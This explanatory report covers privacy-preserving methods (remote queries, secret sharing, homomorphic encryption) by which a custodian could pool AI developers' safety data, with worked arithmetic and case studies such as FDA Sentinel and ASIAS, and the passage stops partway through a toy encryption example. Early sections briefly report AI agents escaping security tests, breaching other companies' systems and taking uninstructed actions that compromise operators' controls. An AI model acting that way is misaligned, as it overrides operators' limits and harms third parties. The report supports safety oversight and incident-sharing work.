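# Privacy-Preserving Computation for Custodians of AI Safety Data

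## What a custodian of AI safety data does and why access to raw data is a problem

Privacy-preserving computation is a family of techniques that let people get answers from data without reading it. Researchers developed most of these techniques with personal data in mind, such as medical records. More recently, people who work on AI governance have taken them up to study how advanced AI systems fail, using evidence held inside the companies that make those systems.

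The companies that train or deploy advanced AI models and own the safety data ("developers" here) have commercial and legal reasons to keep it to themselves, while regulators, researchers and rival developers have reasons to want it. A custodian is an intermediary, often neither a company nor a government, that receives or queries sensitive safety data from developers and reports findings to others. It might publish how many incidents the industry had last month, or confirm that a model passed a test whose questions the developer has never seen.

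The material varies in how much harm it could do in the wrong hands. Incident reports describe times when an AI system did something it should not have, often with the prompts and logs attached. Evaluation results record how a model scored on tests of skills such as hacking. Usage logs contain what people typed and what the model answered, so they expose customers as well as the developer. Test questions have to stay secret because a developer that obtains them can train its model to pass. Model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, are probably the most sensitive, since anyone who copies them has the model and can strip out its safeguards. All of these are raw data, meaning the original records rather than totals or conclusions drawn from them.

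A custodian cannot sensibly add together incident counts from developers who define "incident" differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts as incidents both events that caused real-world harm and near misses that could have, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, uses a narrower definition. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures.

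### Sharing as it works in 2026

Demand for some kind of custodian grew sharply in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case exposed gaps in the law. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This is a strong argument for pooling incident data, because firms found the problem once they knew to look for it.

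Some pooling already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six firms in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws that let people get round a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and "capabilities of concern", such as skills useful in making biological weapons. Recipients may use this information only for nine listed safety and security purposes.

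It is hard to judge how much information has passed through this channel. In February 2026 Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and repositories of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), and that the Forum meant to try sharing with developers outside its membership. The update does not count the items exchanged or name any safeguard that changed as a result. Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades developers on safety, had earlier said that details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. The Forum is only partly a custodian, because sensitive material circulates among its members but outsiders learn little from it.

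MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, launched a broader scheme, the AI Incident Sharing initiative, in October 2024 after working with more than 15 companies (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted community, whose members receive "protected and anonymized" data on incidents elsewhere. Sundar (2025) announced a second round of the parent programme in May 2025, and Cunningham (2026) described work on faster incident reporting, with a further round under way in 2026. Contributors depend on MITRE to protect the original reports and to anonymise what it shares. Anonymising can easily fail when only a few companies could have had the incident.

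The most ambitious scheme, still a draft, is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed in August 2026 by the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites as a precedent NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme that takes reports in confidence so that the whole industry can learn from them. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report cases in which an AI system enters a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that something is wrong. They would also report some near misses. A confidential report would go to SAFE within four business days and, where appropriate, a preliminary public one would follow within 30. Members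 would also preserve prompts, records of the agent's steps, permissions and even credentials as evidence. An Nvidia manager compared these records to an aircraft's flight recorder, which experts open after a crash.

No such exchange is running yet. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists SAFE as a current request for comments. Cybersecurity Dive pointed to a bigger gap, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, do not belong to the alliance.

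Meanwhile, developers disclose on their own terms. In September 2026, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, 2026). Such disclosure is welcome, but the company decides what counts and what to leave out. At the end of November, a US presidential task force was still weighing how developers should share information about safety incidents (THE Journal, *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting*, 2026).

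### Why developers hold back

The Frontier Model Forum's members are the firms that withhold the data, so its account of their motives deserves attention. The Forum writes that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It adds that companies will rationally say less in a voluntary forum if taking part can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. Its members would have to comply with any reporting law, so there is reason to treat its arguments for narrow reporting rules with some caution. Its description of the fear is still credible, because other groups describe the same one. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also finds developers reluctant to disclose information that may increase their legal exposure.

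Outside researchers hold back information for similar reasons. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) found that many people who discover flaws in AI systems never report them, because they lack legal protection and a suitable place to send reports. Others tell only one developer, which leaves other affected developers exposed. The paper proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route reports to every affected party and would in effect be a custodian.

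The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a legal promise that a company's disclosures will not count against it. IAPS recommends one, and also suggests a sort of bond that developers pay on joining and earn back through good-faith participation. GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours. SAFE offers none, and its backers are relying instead on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing threat intelligence. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", though firms that have already joined are less likely to object.

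A safe harbour deals with liability, but not with the risks of the data store that a successful custodian would build up. Suppose every developer sent all its data to one body. A thief who got in would find working jailbreaks and live credentials, already sorted. An employee could leak the records of one company's bad month to a journalist or an investor. Courts and governments could order the custodian to hand over records despite its promise to keep them confidential. Staff who left to work for a rival could exploit what evaluation results had taught them about an unreleased model's capabilities. The custodian itself could press the developer with the worst record for money or favours, and the developer could hardly complain in public. An honest custodian would avoid some of these harms, but it would still be exposed to theft and court orders.

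### Structured transparency

Suppose that in one month developer A counted 3 safety incidents, B counted 0, C counted 7, D counted 2 and E counted 12, for a total of 24. Outsiders have a fair claim to that total, because over time it would show whether the industry is getting better or worse. No developer wants its own count known, especially E. An ordinary custodian would collect all five counts, and quite possibly the 24 reports behind them, to publish the total.

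*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for the aim of releasing the 24 and nothing else. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. The aim is much older than the term. A secret ballot yields a count but hides each vote, and a sniffer dog can clear a bag without anyone seeing what is inside. The paper calls the hardest version an aggregation flow, in which the body doing the computing wants to learn something for itself from other people's data. It may want a general trend, such as the 24, or a rare item, such as the one report that matches a new kind of attack. Nearly all of a custodian's work involves aggregation flows.

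They trace the difficulty to three problems. The copying problem is that once C has sent off its seven reports, it has no technical means of controlling what the recipient does with them and must rely on law and reputation. The bundling problem is that C cannot easily prove the figure 7 without showing the reports, which also contain customers' details and the layout of C's defences. Similarly, someone who shows a driver's licence to prove their age also reveals their address. People usually get round both problems by appointing a third party that everyone allows to look at the data. This creates the recursive oversight problem, because the overseer, such as a custodian holding raw data, now knows more than anyone else and somebody has to watch it.

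Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five components, and they explain each one with a letter in the post.

Input privacy means that those who carry out a computation learn nothing about the data that go into it. In the post, the envelope provides this privacy. For the incident counts, the custodian would arrive at 24 without seeing E's 12. Candidate tools include secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result without showing one another their inputs, and secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a processor.

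Output privacy means that people who receive a result should be unable to infer the underlying data from it. Input privacy alone does not ensure this. If the custodian publishes a total of 24, A, C, D and E can share their counts, subtract them from the total and learn that B had no incidents, however well the computation hid B's figure. Differential privacy limits this kind of inference by adding random noise to published results.

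Input verification is assurance that the data are genuine and complete and come from the stated source. The signature on the letter is the simplest form. A digital signature could show that D submitted the figure 2, but not whether D had five incidents and left out three, which is much harder to verify.

Output verification is assurance that a result came from the agreed computation on the agreed data. Suppose a developer announces that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests in a safety evaluation. Readers would want to know that the score came from the agreed test and counts every failure. A traditional auditor has to read everything to confirm this. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing more, could in principle let the auditor confirm it without reading the data.

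Flow governance covers who may approve, change or stop a computation. For example, a custodian might have permission to count how many chats in the usage logs included questions about nerve agents, and then want to widen the search to named users. If the developer and a privacy group each held a key needed to change the search, the custodian could not widen it alone.

These components conflict, because others can check less when a developer hides more. Trask and colleagues argue that modern tools ease this conflict considerably, but they concede that the copying problem can never truly be solved and that no single technology will be a panacea. They also warn that a perfectly enforced information flow can still be a bad one, and ask "ideal for whom?" For example, five developers who designed their own scheme might agree to release only the total, and the public would never learn that one company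 accounted for half of the 24.

Three years later, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) applied the framework to AI in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. They added a fourth difficulty, the edit problem, in which whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on without the recipient being able to tell. For instance, an auditor who approves a model may have no way of knowing whether the developer has changed it since. They also proposed that companies pool information about accidents in a form that hides who sent each report but proves that the sender was, for example, a real employee of a particular institution. To show the need for this, they cited the many screenshots of Microsoft's Bing chatbot on Twitter, some of them doctored, which made it hard to see what was actually wrong with the system. They suggested that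 groups that own valuable datasets could encourage developers to join by making access conditional on pooling safety data. The paper outlines these uses without testing them.

### What it means to trust a custodian

Here, trusting a party means relying on it when you could neither prevent nor detect its misconduct. C trusts an ordinary custodian in this sense, because C cannot stop an employee of the custodian from copying C's reports and would probably never find out. If every access were recorded in a log that C could inspect and the custodian could not alter, a copy might still harm C, but C would catch the culprit and so would no longer be trusting the custodian on that point. The public is also exposed, because it relies on the custodian to add correctly and on the developers to count honestly.

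Cryptographers distinguish parties who follow the rules but are curious from parties who cheat. A curious custodian computes the agreed sum and publishes the correct total, 24, but also reads all the data it handles. A cheating custodian might run a different computation from the one it promised. Developers can cheat too. If E reports 2 instead of 12, the total drops to 14, which still looks plausible. Protection against curious parties is generally easier to build, but it can fail completely if someone cheats, so it is hard to assess a guarantee without knowing which kind of party it was designed for.

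Trask and colleagues hope that cryptography could replace the threat of legal punishment by making forbidden behaviour impossible. By the same argument, a custodian of AI safety data that cannot see the raw data cannot leak, sell or exploit them, so developers and the public do not need to trust it.

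## Leaving the data with the developer and sending the question to it

The simplest way to keep raw data from a custodian is to leave it with the developer. The custodian writes a short program to answer its question, the developer runs the program on its own server, and only the answer comes back. This arrangement, called a remote query, needs almost no cryptography, and the US Food and Drug Administration has used a version of it at full scale since 2016.

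OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a tutorial from a non-profit that builds privacy software, compares remote queries with three older ways of giving outsiders access to data. The developer can give them a copy, but it then loses control of the data. It can bring auditors on site, as the US government's statistical research centres do. Researchers there leave their electronics outside, work at a secure computer and leave without their results, which an employee produces later if the project passes review. The developer can also build an interface that answers a fixed set of questions, which works well unless someone has a question outside that set. With a remote query, outsiders can ask almost any question they can write as code, provided the developer agrees.

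### How a remote query works

OpenMined's tool for this is PySyft, an open-source Python library. In its tutorial, an auditor wants to know how toxic the answers were in a small usage log from GPT-2, an early language model.

1. The developer starts a server and loads two versions of the log. One is real. The other is mock data, with the same columns and the same number of rows but made-up values.
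2. The auditor opens an account, reads a description of the dataset and downloads the mock version.
3. The auditor writes a program that scores each answer for toxicity, and checks on the mock data that it runs.
4. The auditor submits the program as a request tied to that one dataset.
5. The developer reads the code, tries it on the mock data and may ask for changes.
6. If satisfied, the developer runs the code on the real log, looks at the result and deposits it on the server.
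7. The auditor downloads the result.

Mock data help because it is very hard to write working code for a table you have never seen. The design is weakest at step 6, where the developer sees the answer before the auditor does, and the auditor receives whatever the developer deposits.

OpenMined's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) argues that a company no longer has to decide whether to trust a researcher, only whether to answer a particular question. This is mostly right, but protecting the data then depends on whoever reviews the code. A careless reviewer could approve a program that hides raw records inside a harmless-looking answer.

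### The Dailymotion pilot

The Christchurch Call is a coalition of governments, online services and civil-society groups. It formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019 and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Its members wanted to know whether recommendation algorithms steer people towards extremist material, but the platforms held the evidence. In a pilot that ended in November 2023, OpenMined installed PySyft at the French video site Dailymotion and at LinkedIn, and four outside researchers sent queries to both.

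*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how Dailymotion used this approach. The company loaded data linking each video's title and tags to how heavily its algorithms recommended it, and gave researchers mock data. The researchers proposed to study whether the algorithms amplified suggestive videos, and sent their code with an explanation of the method. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

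*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the data, which covered 10 million recommendations by three algorithms. The "suggestiveness score" was Dailymotion's own measure and combined signs of violence and of sexual content. The main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of scores. The other two recommended only videos that scored below 0.5, perhaps because Dailymotion wanted to protect advertisers or comply with regulation. The main algorithm gave 75% of its recommendations to the top 10% of videos.

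Outsiders would probably not have learned any of this otherwise. Still, the finding depends on a score that the researchers could not check against the videos. Violence and sex are also only a rough guide to the extremist content that the Christchurch Call targets.

The accounts of the pilot conflict on how Dailymotion protected its users. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a profile on the UK government's website, says that the queries at both platforms used differential privacy. Wagh and colleagues write that LinkedIn required this, whereas Dailymotion chose to have its data-governance team approve each query by hand. Their account is more specific, but they also describe one Dailymotion statistic as differentially private.

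LinkedIn's half of the pilot exposed a problem with mock data. The real dataset had about 70 million rows, each recording the top post in somebody's feed. The mock version was smaller, and its values clustered around an average, while the real data had long tails and many outliers. Code that worked on the mock data had problems on the real data, and the researchers needed several rounds of requests to work out why. This mismatch would be a bigger problem for a custodian of AI safety data than for most users, because serious incidents are rare and odd, and mock data are likely to leave out such cases.

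The pilot eased one of the developers' main worries, legal exposure. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* notes that the researchers took on no legal liability because they never saw the underlying data. Beers and Toner add that the companies avoided a lengthy legal review. But the 2025 paper lists OpenMined as the affiliation of all four people who wrote the pilot's technical report. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether a platform would open its server to an auditor it had not chosen to work with.

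### Searching a model's training data

In 2024 OpenMined tried the same method on material closer to AI safety, in what it describes as an audit of proprietary training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, played the part of the developer. The question was whether a language model's training data contained information about particular biological agents. A model trained on a lot of text about a dangerous pathogen may be able to help someone use it, and an auditor who can only chat with the model may not find that out.

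The partners chose a common soil bacterium (*Bacillus subtilis*), influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) as stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but they included a private set, supplied by the UK AI Safety Institute, that was rich in material on these agents. The evaluator's program ranked documents by how often a search term appeared in them, giving more weight to terms that were rare in the collection. It flagged roughly 60. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary, so the evaluator never saw the documents.

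The answer was yes, as the partners knew it would be, but the accuracy varied by search term. For "subtilis", 79% of the documents the search flagged were relevant, and it found 79% of the relevant ones. The figures were 21% and 57% for "influenza", and 11% and 60% for "RSV". EleutherAI argues that missed documents matter more than false alarms, because a large model can learn from a few such documents.

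Calculating these error rates required knowing beforehand which documents were relevant. An auditor of a real developer would not know this, and could easily conclude that the data was clean when the search was poor. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to measure how well their method works before they run it remotely.

### Sentinel and drug safety

Both of those projects were demonstrations. The best evidence that remote queries can work year after year comes from the Sentinel System, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to look for harm from medicines already on sale. In 2007, Congress ordered the FDA to build such a system. The FDA ran a pilot called Mini-Sentinel, then launched the full system in February 2016.

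The FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* describes a system in which health care organisations, called "Data Partners", keep their billing and medical records behind their own firewalls and convert them to a common format. A coordinating centre writes one program and sends it to the partners, who run it and return de-identified results. The FDA helps design the studies and interprets the results, but it does not store the partners' data or have direct access to it.

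By October 2025, the Sentinel Initiative counted 138.7 million people whose new records were still being added to the network. According to its *What's Happening with Sentinel*, 123 drug studies have contributed to FDA regulatory actions or discussions since 2016. One began with a published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. According to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025), the FDA used the network to study how doctors prescribe beta-blockers to children and how often low blood sugar follows. It combined the results with other evidence and approved new warnings on the labels.

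Sentinel has done less well at finding problems nobody thought to ask about. Since 2022 the FDA has also run open-ended searches for unexpected side effects. By the end of 2024 these had produced two statistically significant alerts, and the FDA closed both without a full evaluation. Remote queries alone are therefore unlikely to help a custodian find new kinds of AI failure.

Although the FDA still holds no partner data, Sentinel's users have over time also wanted more detailed records and more direct access to them. Insurance claims lack the clinical detail that some studies need, so the programme built a second network that links claims to electronic health records. Its commercial part covers 21 million people, according to *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)* (2024). When the FDA reconsidered its safety rules for the antipsychotic clozapine, the evidence included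 a review of individual patients' charts that language-processing software sped up. In separate pilots, outside investigators worked directly on data in a secure environment that imitated Sentinel's own.

Sentinel's Data Partners did not make the drugs, so they have little reason to hide a bad result. A custodian of AI safety data would lack this advantage, because an AI developer that answers a query about its own incidents is reporting on itself.

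### ASIAS and aviation safety

The US aviation industry began with something close to remote queries and later moved away from them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in October 2007 with seven airlines. The FAA (2021) describes a difficult start, in which the founders and MITRE first had to settle governance and de-identification rules. MITRE is the non-profit that also runs the AI incident-sharing scheme. Flight Safety Foundation described the original design as one that let the FAA and the airlines query de-identified, aggregate data on private airline servers and the government's own.

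By 2017 the data were leaving the operators. NBAA (2017), the trade association for business aviation, told its members that ASIAS gathers data from operators, removes identifying details and aggregates the rest, with MITRE as the "trusted third party". ASIAS also states that MITRE safeguards the airlines' data in de-identified form. MITRE's analysts therefore work with detailed records, while other airlines see only combined figures. The FAA pays for the programme, but Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) found that FAA inspectors' access remained limited.

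The most likely reason for the change is that separate totals could not answer people's questions. In 2015 the members agreed to combine their data flight by flight, to get a fuller picture of what goes wrong and why. ASIAS credits a 2021 study of faulty landing-guidance signals entirely to this step. Matching different sources' records of the same flight is hard when each source stays on its owner's server and nobody may look at the records.

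ASIAS has grown to more than 220 operators. Its analysis of ground-proximity warnings led the industry to adopt three safety measures, and its work on the risk of mid-air collisions at Denver led to a new approach path for one runway in 2022. In 2014 the industry adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, with no accident to prompt them. The industry's most famous improvement, an 83% fall in the fatal accident rate, came in the decade before ASIAS started, so ASIAS should not be credited with it.

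ASIAS is an awkward precedent for a custodian of AI safety data. It succeeded largely because airlines trusted MITRE and had a promise that nobody would use their data for anything except safety, and technology that made trust unnecessary played little part.

### Where remote queries fall short

Remote queries are stronger on flow governance than on the other four components of structured transparency, but the developer holds all the power. Beers and Toner point out that in every deployment so far, the owner could turn down any question. They want laws that would compel companies to answer important ones, which makes the veto a political problem as well as a technical one. In both the PySyft tutorial and the EleutherAI audit, the owner also saw the result before deciding whether to release it, so a developer could approve a fair question and then withhold an answer it disliked. A custodian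 could discourage this by publishing a list of refusals.

The developer also sees every question, which can reveal a lot. Suppose developer C reports a new way of hijacking AI agents, and the custodian sends A, B, D and E a program that searches their logs for the same attack. All four now know that the attack exists and roughly how it works, and they may guess whose agents it worked on. Secret test questions don't work in this design either, because the developer could read them in the code. Running the test inside a secure enclave can keep them hidden.

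This approach provides neither input verification nor output verification. If developer E deletes 10 of its 12 incidents from the log before running the custodian's program, the program will correctly count 2. E could also leave the log unchanged and type in 2 as the result. OpenMined acknowledges that the basic version of its design requires the auditor to trust that the data are genuine, and has proposed more elaborate versions that would make tampering very difficult. EleutherAI lists as future work proving that the agreed evaluation ran on the promised data.

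Output privacy depends on the safeguards the owner adds. LinkedIn added noise to its answers, whereas Dailymotion relied on staff to notice queries that revealed too much. Staff can judge a single query fairly well, but they may miss two harmless-looking queries whose answers reveal a person's record when one is subtracted from the other.

This approach provides good input privacy for the records but poor input privacy for the answers. If the custodian asked all five developers how many incidents they had last month, it would never see the 24 reports and so could not leak them. But it would know which count came from which developer, and developer E would have to trust it to publish only the total.

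## How secure multiparty computation adds up figures nobody reveals

A remote query can keep the 24 incident reports from the custodian, but the custodian still learns that 12 of them belong to developer E. Secure multiparty computation avoids this by computing the total without any developer revealing its count. The simplest version needs only addition and random numbers, so it is easy to follow by hand.

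### Adding the five counts

Developer C wants to contribute its 7 incidents to the total without telling anyone the number. It splits the 7 into three secret shares, which are random-looking pieces that reveal the number only when someone combines all three. C picks the first two shares, 45 and 80, at random from the numbers 0 to 100. It chooses the third, 84, so that the shares add up to 7 "modulo 101", meaning that their sum, 209, leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101. C sends one share to each of three servers, run by three separate organisations.

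The other developers do the same with their own counts. Each server then adds up the shares it has received and publishes the remainder.

| Developer | Secret count | Share sent to server 1 | Share sent to server 2 | Share sent to server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 17 | 62 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 90 | 33 | 79 |
| C | 7 | 45 | 80 | 84 |
| D | 2 | 58 | 11 | 34 |
| E | 12 | 71 | 96 | 47 |
| Total, modulo 101 | 24 | 79 | 80 | 67 |

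The three published numbers, 79, 80 and 67, add up to 226, and subtracting 202, which is twice the modulus, leaves 24. The method works because the fifteen shares have the same total whether you add them by row or by column. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, since a true total of 125 would also come out as 24. Real systems therefore use a very large modulus.

Suppose the organisations running servers 2 and 3 collude by secretly pooling the shares they hold. They have 80 and 84 from C. If the missing share is 38, C had no incidents. If it is 45, C had 7, and if it is 50, C had 12. Every count from 0 to 100 fits exactly one value of the missing share, and each value is equally likely, so the two organisations know no more about C than they did before. If all three collude, they can add C's shares and recover the 7.

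A faster computer would not help the two colluders, because they have nothing to decrypt. Most encryption depends on the unproven assumption that some mathematical problem has no quick solution. Basic secret sharing does not, but in practice systems tend to depend on it anyway, because developers send the shares over the internet under ordinary encryption. Someone who recorded all three of C's messages and later broke that encryption would have the count.

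### Lost servers, multiplication and cheats

With this kind of sharing, the total is lost if one server fails. Threshold sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids this problem. C draws a straight line that starts at height 7 and rises by a random amount at each step, say 20. The line's heights after one, two and three steps are 27, 47 and 67, and C sends one height to each server. Any two servers can reconstruct the line and trace it back to 7. One server cannot, because its point fits a line from every possible starting height. The servers can still compute the total, because the five developers' lines add up to a line that starts at 24. However, two colluding organisations can now read C's count, where previously it took three. Using a curve instead of a line raises the number of servers needed.

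Some questions require multiplication. For example, the custodian might want to weight each developer's incident count by a severity score that is also secret. If C had 7 incidents with an average severity of 5, the servers need to turn shares of 7 and 5 into shares of 35. In a standard method devised by Donald Beaver, the servers prepare in advance shares of two random numbers that none of them knows, say 4 and 9, and shares of their product, 36.

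1. The servers reveal the differences 7 − 4 = 3 and 5 − 9 = −4. These give nothing away, because 4 and 9 were random.
2. They rewrite 7 × 5 as (4 + 3) × (9 − 4), which is 36 + (3 × 9) − (4 × 4) − (3 × 4) = 35.
3. Everyone now knows the 3 and the −4, and each server has its own shares of 36, 9 and 4. Each can therefore work out a share of 35 without anyone seeing the number itself.

The servers then throw the random numbers away, because using them twice would leak information. A computer program can be broken into additions and multiplications, so in principle the servers can compute anything this way. Additions add almost no overhead because each server does them alone. Multiplications account for most of the overhead because they use up prepared numbers and require the servers to exchange messages.

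The methods so far protect only against organisations that are curious but follow the rules. A cheat running server 1 in the table could publish 69 instead of 79, which would cut the total to 14, and nobody would notice. With threshold sharing, three honest points lie on one line, so if the three servers' points don't line up, somebody has cheated, though it isn't clear who. With a fourth server, the three honest points would still line up, which would identify the cheat.

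The sharing in the table needs a different check. The servers hold shares of a secret key that no server has in full. Alongside every number, they hold shares of a tag, which is the number multiplied by the key. To lower the total by 10 without being caught, a cheating server would have to lower the tag by 10 times the key, an amount it cannot calculate. A guess would have a 1 in 101 chance of being right here, and almost no chance with a realistic modulus. A cheating server can still refuse to finish the computation, and none of these checks stops a developer from entering a false count.

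### What the guarantee covers

Cryptographers define the guarantee by comparison with an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy custodian who hears the five counts in private, announces 24 and forgets everything else. A protocol is secure if a group of colluding parties could have produced everything they see during it from only their own secrets and the announced result, which means that nothing leaks beyond the result. The guarantee holds only if the number of colluders stays within the protocol's limit and, in more efficient versions, only if everyone follows the rules.

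The result can still reveal a lot. Any four developers can pool their counts and subtract them from the total of 24 to find the fifth's. No protocol can prevent this, because they could do the same if the perfectly trustworthy custodian had computed the total.

The danger grows with each extra statistic, as an early proposal for financial supervisors illustrates. Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011), in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, argued that regulators had missed warning signs of the 2008 crisis because firms such as AIG and Lehman Brothers did not have to report their borrowing and other risks. Their protocol needs no separate servers. Every pair of banks privately exchanges random numbers. Each bank adds the random numbers it received to its secret figure, subtracts the ones it sent and publishes the result. When the banks add up these results, the random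 numbers cancel out and leave the true total. They tested it on the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. Those figures were already public, so this demonstration gives no evidence that banks would take part.

Abbe and colleagues point out that two secure sums are enough to calculate a concentration index, which measures how far a few firms dominate a total. The first sum adds the five AI developers' incident counts and comes to 24. Each developer then squares its own count, and the second sum adds the squares: 9 + 0 + 49 + 4 + 144 = 206. Dividing 206 by 24 squared gives an index of 0.36, compared with 0.20 if all five had the same number of incidents. The public could see that the incidents were concentrated without any developer being named.

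Only seven sets of five whole numbers add up to 24 and have squares that add up to 206, and only one of them contains a 3. Developer A knows its own count is 3, so without colluding with anyone, it can work out that the other four are 0, 2, 7 and 12. It would only have to guess which developer had the 12. This could happen even if the protocol worked perfectly, so a custodian with few contributors has to be careful about which statistics it releases, and may need to add noise to them.

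Abbe and colleagues also expect secrecy to make firms more honest, since a bank has little to gain by lying about a figure that stays hidden. Secrecy seems less likely to have this effect on AI developers, who might understate their incidents to keep the industry's total low and delay regulation.

### The Boston wage-gap study

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the mayor's office and local employers, wanted payroll data to measure the gap between men's and women's pay. Employers supported the study but worried about the legal and commercial risks of handing over the data. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) reports that the third parties organisers asked to hold the data also feared lawsuits. Without a custodian, the study stalled until Boston University offered to run it with multiparty computation.

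*Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes the design, which amounts to secret sharing with two shares.

1. The council creates a pair of encryption keys, publishes one and keeps the other.
2. Each employer adds a random number to each of its pay totals and sends the disguised totals to the university's server.
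3. The employer encrypts the random numbers with the council's public key and sends those to the server too.
4. The server adds up the disguised totals from all employers.
5. The council decrypts the random numbers, adds them up and subtracts them, which leaves the true total.

Employers needed only a web browser and a spreadsheet. They could log in at any time and resubmit if they found a mistake. The server would not release a result with fewer than five contributors, a minimum the five AI developers would only just meet.

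About 40 employers took part in 2015 and about 70 in 2016. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that 101 organisations supplied data on 125,000 employees in the latest round, and that the gap shrank from 21 cents on the dollar in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025. The method has spread beyond the city because a 2024 state law requires large employers to report the make-up of their workforces. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report & Dashboard* (2026) combines multiparty computation with differential privacy and covers about 760,000 employees of private and non-profit organisations. These employees make up only about 37% of the relevant workforce, so the data were incomplete despite the legal duty to report and strong encryption.

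The main weakness is that the university and the council could read every employer's figures if they colluded. Lapets and colleagues accepted this risk because both bodies depend on their reputations and would face legal trouble if anyone found out. They also assumed that both would follow the protocol. A version that could withstand cheating would have needed a list of participants in advance, or some way to link each submission to its sender. The designers preferred to keep submissions unlinked and the system easy to use.

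The mathematics did not reassure some employers, who insisted that the university and the council sign non-disclosure agreements for data that were meaningless in their disguised form. Lapets and colleagues suggest that a "non-collusion agreement" with civil penalties would protect contributors better, and the same is probably true for AI developers. A promise not to disclose adds little when neither organisation can read the data alone. The remaining risk is that the two collude to read the data, which a non-collusion agreement would prohibit.

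The study took two years to get from idea to launch. Himmelsbach and colleagues found that most of the cost was people's time, spent explaining the method and persuading employers. The organisers also have to settle every question before a round begins, because nobody can go back to the raw data to answer a new one. This would be a serious limitation for a custodian investigating incidents, who often won't know what to ask until they see the first answers.

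### Homomorphic encryption and SCRAM

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the incident example, the developers would send encrypted counts to a single server, which would add them up, and whoever held the key would decrypt only the total.

In a toy version, all the arithmetic is modulo 1009 and the secret key is 37. To encrypt a count, a developer multiplies it by 20 and adds a small random error. The developer then hides the result by adding a random number multiplied by 37, and sends that random number along with the encrypted count.

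- Developer A encrypts 3 with an error of 1 and the random number 100. This gives 60 + 1 + 3,700, which leaves a remainder of 734.
- Developer C encrypts 7 with an error of −2 and the random number 200. This gives 140 − 2 + 7,400, which leaves a remainder of 475.
- The server adds 734 and 475 to get 1,209, which leaves a remainder of 200. It also adds the random numbers to get 300.
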